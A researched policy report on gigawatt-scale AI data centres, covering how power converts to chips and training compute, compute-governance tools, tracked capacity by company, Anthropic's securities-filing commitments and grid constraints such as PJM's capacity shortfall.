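# Gigawatt-scale AI computing: power, chips and what governments can track

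## What a gigawatt of AI computing means

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers specialised for training and running AI models. Companies usually state its size in watts of electricity rather than number of chips. The largest one known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, in late November 2026 is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it, the AI company Anthropic uses it, and its computers can draw 1,037 megawatts (MW), a little over one gigawatt (GW). AI companies are now moving from single sites of about that size to plans for tens of gigawatts each. For comparison, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that all the world's AI computing drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026.

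To estimate how large a model a site could train, a regulator needs to know how many chips it has, how fast each one is and how long they spend on one task. A figure in gigawatts is enough for most of a grid engineer's work but not for this estimate, because two sites with the same electrical capacity can differ severalfold in computing capacity. Converting gigawatts to computing capacity takes only simple arithmetic, though, and most of the inputs are public.

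### What the buildings contain and what they do

AI data centres use chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that the American company NVIDIA dominates, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips. The chips are mounted in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. NVIDIA's current standard rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove such concentrated heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat. A substation connects the site to the public grid, and backup generators, usually diesel, supply power during outages. Some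 sites also have on-site power, which is generated at or beside the data centre and reaches it without passing through the public grid.

The same chips can be used for training and inference. In training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model, whether for customers or inside the company. Computer scientists measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. FLOP is the number of operations performed, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s its speed. "Training compute" means the total operations used to train a model, excluding those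 used to run it afterwards.

Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes around 10²⁶ operations and a single chatbot answer takes around 10¹⁴, so one training run equals about a trillion answers. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and would reach that total after giving each of them a thousand answers. Companies also use many times the compute of a final training run on experiments, dead ends and models they never release. A gigawatt of chips may be doing any of these kinds of work, or several at once.

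### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which energy is used, so energy is power multiplied by time. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) continuously for a year consumes 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Seattle consumes about 9 TWh a year, which Epoch AI converts to an average draw of 1 GW. Wires and power stations must be big enough to meet a site's demand in gigawatts at any given moment, while the fuel burned over a year depends on its consumption in terawatt-hours. Grid operators worry first about meeting demand at each moment, and they call a customer a "large load" if its demand is big enough to need its own connection study.

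A data centre's power can mean either its IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, or its facility power, the capacity of the whole site, including cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI finds that facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, and the 96 sites in its database have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Engineers normally calculate it from a year's energy use, but the ratio at full load matters more for capacity because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls this ratio peak PUE and assumes it is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is specific evidence for another value.

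The distinction matters when a company announces "one gigawatt" without saying which kind of power it means. If the figure is facility power, the IT power is between 670 and 830 MW, and the site has between a sixth and a third less computing than it would with a gigawatt of IT power. Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, has 824 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's data. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is about 1.15 GW of facility power, close to the 1.2 GW planned by Crusoe, the company building the campus. Comparing that 1.2 GW with New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power would wrongly suggest that Abilene is the larger of the two.

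Data centers also use less power on average than their capacity. Chips sit idle between jobs and operators take equipment down for maintenance, so average draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. A site with 1 GW of IT power and 1.3 GW of facility power would use 11.4 TWh a year if it always ran at full load, but in practice it would use about 7 to 9 TWh.

### From one gigawatt to chips

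Epoch AI converts IT power into computing with three formulas:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Performance = chip quantity × FLOP/s per chip

H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rated maximum power draw for one chip. The ordinary processors, memory and connections in the chip's server also draw power, as do the network switches and management computers outside it. Epoch AI estimates from NVIDIA's designs that a server draws 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, and that all IT equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers. IT equipment therefore draws about 1.74 times the power of the GPUs. Multiplying by a peak PUE of 1.4 brings the total to 2.44, so about 41% of the electricity entering a typical site at full load reaches the GPUs.

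The last formula converts the result into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, the chip that most AI companies wanted in 2023 and 2024, measured by peak 8-bit performance. An 8-bit number occupies eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit rate because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

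Suppose 1 GW of IT power runs NVIDIA's B200-class chips, in the version used in the 72-GPU rack (the GB200). Each chip draws 1,200 watts and performs 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

- Power per chip with overheads: 1,200 W × 1.74 = 2,088 W.
- Chips: 10⁹ W ÷ 2,088 W ≈ 479,000, or about 6,650 racks.
- Performance: 479,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.
- H100-equivalents: 2.4 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.2 million.

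At Epoch AI's typical costs such a site requires about $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks.

The inputs match the manufacturer's documents once the advertised speeds are halved. NVIDIA's Blackwell data sheet (2026) lists up to 1,200 watts for this chip and 10 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, or 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That speed is a "sparse" figure, which assumes that zeros fall in a pattern that lets the hardware skip half of the calculations. Frontier training does not generally work that way, so the relevant figure is the "dense" rate, which a footnote on the sheet gives as one half. The same correction applies to the H100. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 teraFLOPS, and half of that is the 1.979 × 10¹⁵ in the formula. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a page from the independent chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also lists 1,200 watts and 5,000 dense teraFLOPS for the Blackwell chip.

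The power overheads are less certain than the chip's own figures. NVIDIA (2026) gives a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for a different product, a server with eight slightly slower B200s, or 1.79 kilowatts per GPU. With the factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the server, a gigawatt then supports 491,000 chips, or 1.12 million H100e. SemiAnalysis uses 1.87 kilowatts per GB200 chip, which already includes a share of the cooling, and this gives about 535,000 chips, or 1.35 million H100e. So 1.2 million is a reasonable central value, though it could easily be 10% too high or too low.

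For Abilene's 824 MW, the formulas give just under 1.0 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1.02 million. The match suggests the arithmetic is right, but it is weak evidence about the site because Epoch AI uses the same kind of model for its estimates.

### What a gigawatt can train

No training run performs operations at the peak rate. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and now and then one fails and the run restarts from a saved copy. The share of peak performance that a run actually achieves is its utilisation, and 30% is a plausible assumption. (It has nothing to do with the 60 to 80% above, which concerns electricity. A chip that is waiting for data still draws power.) If one company gives the whole gigawatt to one training run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the result is

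2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s × 0.30 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of about 100,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. At 30% utilisation, that cluster would have needed 97 days, so both the utilisation and the 90 days are of the right order. The gigawatt site could repeat the training in about eight days. It could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, Ostrovsky's rounder figure, in 39 hours.

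A 90-day training run using a full gigawatt site would take about eleven times as much compute as Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown around fivefold a year, and at that pace it grows elevenfold in a year and a half. A run of this size would therefore be roughly on trend at the start of 2027. Companies may not use a whole site this way, however, because much of their capacity goes to customers and experiments.

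### Why gigawatts alone mislead

The calculation above assumes one kind of chip and one number format. Changing either changes the result considerably, as repeating the calculation for four generations of NVIDIA hardware shows.

| Chip | Chips per GW | 16-bit FLOP/s | 8-bit FLOP/s | 4-bit FLOP/s | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 688,000 | 0.7 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | – | 0.69 million |
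| GB200 | 479,000 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 1.2 million |
| GB300 | 411,000 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 1.0 million |
| Rubin | 400,000 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 7.0 × 10²¹ | 14 × 10²¹ | 3.5 million |

The H100 row uses the figure of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the paper that set out the case for governing AI through its hardware. The Rubin row scales up a 100 MW configuration that NVIDIA publishes for its newest chip, now in full production. If those 100 MW include cooling, Rubin's advantage per gigawatt of IT power is larger than the table shows.

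A gigawatt of Rubin chips has about five times the 8-bit capacity of a gigawatt of H100s, but only a little over twice the 16-bit capacity. The GB300 is newer than the GB200 but delivers fewer H100e per gigawatt, because its gains are in memory and 4-bit work, which suits inference. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists it at 1,400 watts with the 8-bit rate unchanged. The GB300 row assumes the GB200's overheads, which may slightly understate its H100e per gigawatt. A company that filled a site with GB300s rather than GB200s would appear to have less capacity on the H100e measure, even though the site suited its purposes better.

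Marketing conventions also make chips harder to compare. NVIDIA quotes Rubin's 8-bit training rate as 17.5 petaFLOPS dense and Blackwell's as 10 petaFLOPS sparse. Comparing these figures directly gives an improvement of 1.75 times, but the true ratio is 3.5 because Blackwell's dense rate is 5 petaFLOPS. US export rules account for different number formats by using total processing performance (TPP), the operation rate in trillions per second multiplied by the bit length. The GB200 scores 40,000 in all three formats because its rate halves from 10,000 at 4 bits to 5,000 at 8 and 2,500 at 16. Some chips' scores still vary by format, and the GB300 scores 40,000 at 8 bits but 60,000 at 4.

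Real sites show the same spread. New Carlisle leads the world in IT power but ranks third in computing, with 818,000 H100e in Epoch AI's data. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.11 million H100e on 946 MW. Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, has 637,000 H100e on less than 473 MW, so it gets at least 1.7 times as much computing per watt as New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own Trainium chips. Computing is also growing faster than power, so tracking gigawatts alone understates the buildout's growth. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months and the record for computing every seven, which implies that computing per watt at record sites doubles about every two years.

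### The case for compute governance

Compute governance means observing or regulating AI development through the chips, data centres and operations it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that compute matters because models have grown steadily more capable as developers used more of it. The amount used for notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. The paper also argues that governments can act on compute because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few suppliers make it. Data, algorithms and skilled people are harder to detect, withhold and measure, and their supply is less concentrated. The paper suggests that a government able to detect and measure compute could learn who is building what, direct capacity toward uses it favours and enforce its rules.

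Larger computing sites are easier to detect. In 2024 the paper described clusters that drew dozens of megawatts, in buildings as large as several football fields, with cooling plant and permits to match. A gigawatt campus is far harder to hide than those. But the paper concedes that finding a data centre does not identify the models on it, and Epoch AI, which works from satellite images and permits, sometimes does not know who uses a site even when its analysis is otherwise complete. Its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%, and sites under 100 MW probably account for a good part of the rest. If developers learn to train one model across many such sites, large training runs will be harder to detect by size. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds it unclear whether training methods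 that need little communication between sites can keep up with the frontier, and describes work on detecting them as preliminary.

Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, because it is a physical object with finite capacity. They can close a user's account or, at worst, unplug the chip. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A trained model is more like the algorithm than the chip. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development, puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on a handful. Control over chips is therefore most effective before and during training, and much less effective once someone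 releases or steals the weights. Smuggling weakens control at the earlier stage too, because smuggled chips may leave no formal records and a government must identify a chip's owner before it can give that owner orders.

The arithmetic above works because computing can be measured. Inspectors can count chips, manufacturers publish their speeds, and a legislature can set a compute threshold, which is a number or rate of operations above which a legal duty applies. It is less certain how much capability a given number of operations represents. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, and Barnett cites estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a model today would take the whole gigawatt for 90 days. After two years of 3-fold progress, a developer could train an equally capable model in the same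 time with 111 MW, which is still a large industrial site. After two years of 60-fold progress, the developer would need only 0.28 MW, or two racks.

It is unclear where in the range the true rate lies, though *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year, near the bottom. Developers can also get capable models with less training compute by letting a model compute for longer before it answers, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, or adapting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of its original training compute, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. The count is still useful because, as Ostrovsky observes, savings have so far gone into bigger models rather than smaller data centres, so the most capable models at any given date still come from the largest sites. But a fixed number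 of operations cannot mark the same level of danger year after year, so *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers a closer look.

Few suppliers make the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs in 2024. Barnett still calls the supply chain extremely concentrated in 2026 and thinks a new way of making chips without giant factories is unlikely in the near term. This concentration helps governments track new chips as they leave the factory, but it does little to help them track the millions already sold, which Barnett considers considerably harder. The suppliers also answer to different governments. Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, on its own Ascend chips.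 Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, or about 78,000 H100e, which is small beside the American sites but large enough to train a frontier model of 2025.

### Three test cases

This report compares governance tools by applying each to the same three hypothetical cases. The single campus is a site with 1 GW of IT power that one US company owns and uses. The scattered sites have the same 1 GW spread over forty rented sites of 25 MW each. The foreign rental is a 10 MW site in a third country, whose owner rents it to a company headquartered in China. All three cases use GB200 chips and assume a peak PUE of 1.4 and 30% utilisation during training.

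| | Single campus | One scattered site | Foreign rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1 GW | 25 MW | 10 MW |
| Facility power | 1.4 GW | 35 MW | 14 MW |
| Chips | 479,000 | 12,000 | 4,800 |
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 6.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| H100e | 1.2 million | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| Training compute in 90 days | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |

Compute governance works best when the computing is on a single campus. A campus is easy to spot, and the same company owns and uses it, under the law of one country.

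The forty scattered sites hold as many chips as the campus, but each has about 170 racks and would look like an ordinary industrial tenant. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave a cluster of 20,000 H100s as its example of an AI supercomputer, and that cluster would draw only a little more power than one of these 25 MW sites. One site could now train a model of around 10²⁶ operations by itself in about two months. All forty together match the campus only if the developer can link them well enough to work on one model. Because the sites are rented, the permits and electricity bills may all be in landlords' names.

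The foreign rental has a capacity of 12,000 H100e, about a sixth of that of Huawei's site at Horinger, and would need 161 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The difficulty is jurisdiction rather than size, because the chips are American-designed and located in a second country, while the company that decides what to run on them answers to the government of a third. The owner can cut off the customer's access at any time, but only if it knows who the customer is and wants to do so.

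## Capacity that is running, under construction, contracted and announced

The tens of gigawatts in AI companies' plans can be running, under construction, contracted or only announced, and one project can be in several of these states at once. The table defines each state and applies it to an imaginary 2 GW campus that is half finished and fully leased to one customer.

| State | Definition | The half-finished campus |
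|---|---|---|
| Running | Installed equipment can draw the power today | 1 GW |
| Under construction | Builders have started work, but nobody can use the power yet | 1 GW |
| Contracted | A customer has signed to buy or lease the capacity, whether or not work has begun | 2 GW |
| Announced | A company has stated the figure in public, with or without a contract | 2 GW |

The last column adds up to 6 GW for a campus that will never hold more than 2 GW, because the contracted and announced figures include buildings already counted as running or under construction. Running capacity and capacity under construction can be added together because they are separate parts of the campus.

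Definitions of "running" differ. Epoch AI dates a site's first operation from the first sign of live electrical load, or of a finished building with power and cooling equipment. By default, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and that milestone. Some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when the first cluster of computers comes online. Epoch AI's milestone for reaching 1 GW refers to facility power rather than IT power.

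### Why the totals overlap

At most large AI sites, one company owns the site and another uses it, and both may count its capacity in their totals. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, but IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes a deal that gives Anthropic over 300 MW there, with roughly 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. The four largest American sites, New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, have 3.4 GW of IT power between them. Epoch AI lists Amazon and Anthropic as owner and user of New Carlisle, Oracle and OpenAI at Abilene, Microsoft and OpenAI at Atlanta, and SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor at Colossus 2. If each of these companies counted the full capacity of every site it owned or used, their totals would add up to 7.8 GW.

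Announcements overstate capacity because some of it arrives late or never gets built. Stargate is a building programme whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX. According to Xpert.Digital, the partners first announced ten gigawatts and $500 billion, while trackers now consider high single digits of gigawatts realistic for the United States. Contracts are firmer than announcements, but many state a maximum ("up to 5 GW") or let the customer leave early.

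### What is running

In late November 2026, five sites accounted for about a quarter of the 15.1 GW of IT power in Epoch AI's database: New Carlisle (1,037 MW), Colossus 2 (946 MW), Abilene (824 MW), Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW) and DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia (473 MW).

The order at the top is uncertain. A July 2026 copy of Epoch AI's data page lists Colossus 2 first by power, while the November pages list New Carlisle first. *Data Centers 2026*, by Data Center Richness, compared Epoch AI's tracker with SemiAnalysis's, which ranked New Carlisle fourth. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). For New Carlisle, that range is 740 to 1,450 MW, so its 10% lead over Colossus 2 may not be real.

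Later evidence can also change estimates for sites that are already running. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site had the most computing capacity of any site, with 760,000 H100e in operation. By late November, Prometheus had dropped out of Epoch AI's top five, and the fifth-placed site had 637,000. Unless Meta removed chips, Epoch AI must have cut its estimate by at least 16%.

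Growth in the total capacity listed in Epoch AI's database does not measure growth in the world's capacity, because Epoch AI keeps adding existing sites. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in late 2025, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing. The database had 86 sites in September 2026 and 96 in November.

The record for a single site is a better measure of growth, since a tracker that misses small sites will probably still find the largest. The record for computing has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. The computing estimate comes from a line fitted to only ten record-setting observations since August 2024. When Epoch AI varied the data at random within its margins of error, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year.

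The size of the largest site has also grown unevenly. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, at 1.1 million H100e, until the second half of 2027. It then expects growth to return to the trend, with 3.5 million H100e at QTS Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Its June table names no user for Cedar Rapids, so outsiders may know the capacity of a future largest site without knowing who its tenant is.

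The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics, separately uses satellite images to track 93 large "AI factories" that companies are building or expanding, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when the sites are complete. The 17 GW figure lies between Epoch AI's totals for IT power (15.1 GW) and facility power (19.6 GW). This agreement is reassuring, but the two organisations use similar evidence and probably follow many of the same sites. The IEA's figures imply that total capacity doubled at least every eight months, faster than the record for a single site, because the number of sites grew along with their size.

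The IEA expects these 93 sites to add the other 33 GW of the 50. It puts the present capacity of all data centres at 120 GW and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, of which three quarters, or 90 GW, would be for AI. The 93 sites would supply little more than a third of that 90 GW, and the rest would have to come from smaller sites or from campuses still at an early stage.

### Company by company

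The site table behind Epoch AI's June analysis allows a rough count of the capacity each company had running at the start of that month. The last column gives each company's largest tracked project and its planned size, mostly from Epoch AI's November ranking. Epoch AI tracks a planned site only once construction has started, so these figures cover capacity that is running or under construction.

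| Company | Running at sites with no other listed user | Running at shared sites | Largest project, when complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.66 million H100e | 1.03 million (with Microsoft) | Stargate New Mexico, 1,750 MW, 2028 |
| Anthropic | 1.35 million | 0.67 million (with SpaceXAI, Cursor and G42) | New Carlisle, 1,925 MW, 2028 |
| Google | 1.70 million | – | Goodnight, 2.0 million H100e, 2027 |
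| Meta | 1.30 million | – | Hyperion, 1,632 MW, 2028 |
| Microsoft | 0.14 million | 1.03 million (with OpenAI) | Fairwater Wisconsin, 2,263 MW, 2028 |
| SpaceXAI | – | 0.56 million (with Anthropic and Cursor) | Colossus 2, 1,531 MW, 2027 |

These totals are mostly too low. The database covered only about 26% of the world's AI computing at the end of March, and according to the November figures, New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta have since added about 1.6 million H100e together. Meta's total is the exception, because it includes the old estimate for Prometheus. The table still shows that the companies build differently. Google spreads its 1.7 million H100e over 13 sites, none of which had more than about 310,000 in June, while more than half of Meta's was at Prometheus.

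OpenAI has disclosed the total power of its data centres, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts to about 1.7 million H100e of running capacity. Stargate's announced ten gigawatts includes the parts of the programme under construction or in operation, so adding Abilene's 824 MW or New Mexico's 1,750 MW to it would count that capacity twice.

The largest and least direct estimate of Anthropic's capacity comes from 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm that pieced together the company's chip and power deals. It concluded that capacity would grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to over 30 GW by the end of the decade, though it concedes that its timing could be imprecise. The firm also reports that the chip designer Broadcom told investors in September to expect 5 GW of demand from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. An earlier tally in InterCapital's *Meet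 the father of Claude* includes up to 5 GW from Amazon and about 3.5 GW from Google and Broadcom, or 8.5 GW at most. Only the 2 GW was running at the start of 2026, and the other figures are for contracts and expected orders.

To reach 30 GW, Anthropic would have to add 28 GW, nearly a third of the AI capacity that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. That is possible, but under that forecast it would leave about 62 GW for every other company, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the whole Chinese industry. If each of the largest companies announces a plan of similar size, either the forecast is too low or some of the plans will fail.

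### What a securities filing reveals

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. An S-1 is the prospectus that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's is the most detailed financial disclosure yet by a company whose main business is frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027.

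Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes the filing's contracts individually, and the table gives the seven largest with a fixed or maximum price. The Google figure comes from the amended filing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
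|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | On default only |
| Google | TPUs | About $121 billion | To July 2033 | After a breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | NVIDIA | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | After a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | NVIDIA | At least $45 billion | To May 2033 | After a breach or failure to deliver |
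| Nscale | NVIDIA | Up to $45 billion | Into 2033 | After a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | NVIDIA | About $41 billion | Into 2034 | After a breach, missed milestones or, for most of it, failure to secure the site |

These contracts add up to about $644 billion. The amended filing puts total commitments at $895.4 billion, so roughly $250 billion is in other leases and deals. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* quotes the filing's statement that "substantially all" of the total commitments relate to compute and infrastructure. The $895.4 billion excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips and over $20 billion of AMD chips that Anthropic expects to pay for, because those deals don't set a dollar amount.

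Earlier press totals were lower because they counted different things. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that in September Reuters saw a confidential draft listing at least $518 billion in commitments across six partners. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that amount or had to pay it regardless of use. The draft capped the SpaceXAI deal at $84.5 billion rather than $120.5 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating these totals as interchangeable, and the same caution applies to gigawatt figures.

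Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The amended filing reports a nine-month increase of $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies spending of about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. Part of the increase came from higher prices, because Anthropic ran short of capacity and bought computing on more expensive short-term contracts. About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months, nearly twice the annualized third-quarter spending, so the company expects to have far more capacity in late 2027 than it has now.

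Tom's Hardware reports, however, that the filing contains no gigawatt figures and no breakdown by type of chip. A regulator who tried to infer power from contract values instead could be off by a factor of four. Amazon's $110 billion for up to 5 GW over ten years comes to $2.2 billion per gigawatt per year, while Broadcom's $161 billion comes to $9.2 billion if it buys the 3.5 GW in InterCapital's table over five years. Part of the gap arises because the Amazon calculation divides a minimum payment by a maximum capacity, and the Broadcom figures may not cover the same equipment.

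The filing also doesn't break down Anthropic's compute by workload, because the company runs it as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but the accounts allow rough bounds. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, at most 27% of the compute bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and internal use. A government could learn from these figures that most of Anthropic's computing does not serve customers, but not how much went into any one training run, which is the quantity a compute threshold depends on.

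Suppliers' filings sometimes include details that the customer's filing omits. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a July filing by the data-centre company TeraWulf, which shows Anthropic leasing about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus for twenty years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic's deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its securities filings. Ownership can be even harder to trace. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion arrangement in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, so neither Broadcom nor Anthropic will own them. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* adds that other partners provide the land,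 power and operations under a strategy called Anthropic Direct.

Among the test cases, securities filings work best for the single campus, if its owner sells shares or bonds to the public. The owner could hardly leave out an investment of about $38 billion, although the filing might not state the site's power. The scattered sites would probably appear as one large sum for rented computing, without addresses, and a 25 MW lease may be too small for a landlord to list separately. The foreign rental, an investment of around $380 million, might not appear at all if neither its owner nor its tenant files in the United States.

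### From 1 GW to 10 GW

Going from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW to 10 GW takes about 3.3 doublings. At ten months per doubling, the first 10 GW site would open around August 2029, 33 months after November 2026. It would have two thirds as much IT power as all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have today combined. Filled with GB200s, it would provide computing power equal to about 12 million H100s, or about 35 million if filled with Rubin chips.

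Known projects suggest a later date for the first 10 GW site. On the ten-month trend, the largest site in the second quarter of 2028 should have about 3.5 GW, but the largest that Epoch AI expects by then is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.26 GW. Growth from New Carlisle to Fairwater Wisconsin implies a doubling about every 16 months, and at that rate the first 10 GW site would arrive in early 2031. The list of known projects may be incomplete, because companies now build large sites in under two years and could still start one in time for 2028. Computing may keep to its trend even if power does not. Hyperion, for example, is projected to have 3.7 million H100e on 1,632 MW, which is nearly twice as much computing per gigawatt as Colossus 2.

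A single company will probably reach 10 GW before a single site does. 22V Research's figures for Anthropic imply that its capacity doubles every 12 to 15 months, which would bring it to 10 GW during 2028. No tracked campus will reach 2.5 GW by then, so the capacity would have to be spread over many sites.

All of these dates assume that companies will keep wanting larger single sites rather than spreading the same capacity more widely, that grids and chip factories can keep up, and that funding will remain available. In June, Epoch AI calculated that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing and selling shares. Its August study of Anthropic nevertheless found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic had about $132 billion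 in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough for the $70 billion due within a year but only a seventh of its total commitments. The rest depends on revenue, whose growth slowed in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If demand weakened, Anthropic could give up the SpaceXAI capacity first, on 90 days' notice. The site's capacity in gigawatts would stay the same whether the chips ran for someone else or sat idle.

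## Connecting gigawatt sites to the grid

Calling the grid a bottleneck for AI can mean any of four things. A region may have too few power stations to meet peak demand. It may have enough power stations but too few lines to carry the power to the site. Completing connection studies and getting equipment may take longer than building the data centre. A site with enough power and lines may still disrupt other customers' supply by changing its demand too quickly. Even after one of these problems is solved, another can delay a finished campus.

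Most of the American evidence comes from two grid operators, which balance supply and demand from moment to moment and plan the network. PJM Interconnection serves 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) covers most of Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates PJM and five other operators but has little authority over ERCOT, whose sales stay within one state.

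### Enough generation at peak

A region needs enough power stations to meet demand in its busiest hour, even if much of that capacity is idle at night. PJM secures this capacity through auctions. Owners of power stations promise that their stations will be available during a future year, some customers promise to cut their demand when asked, and all of them receive the same price per megawatt per day. PJM aims to buy enough capacity to limit shortages to one in ten years.

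It has now missed that target twice in a row. PJM (2026) reported that its July auction, for the year starting in June 2028, left the region with 149,182 MW, which is 6,831 MW (4.4%) short. The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short, the first time the region as a whole had missed the target. The price reached the FERC-approved cap of $325 per megawatt per day. PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7%, so the shortfall thins reserves and raises the risk of blackouts but does not make them certain. The missing capacity would supply almost five sites like the single campus, which has 1.4 GW of facility power.

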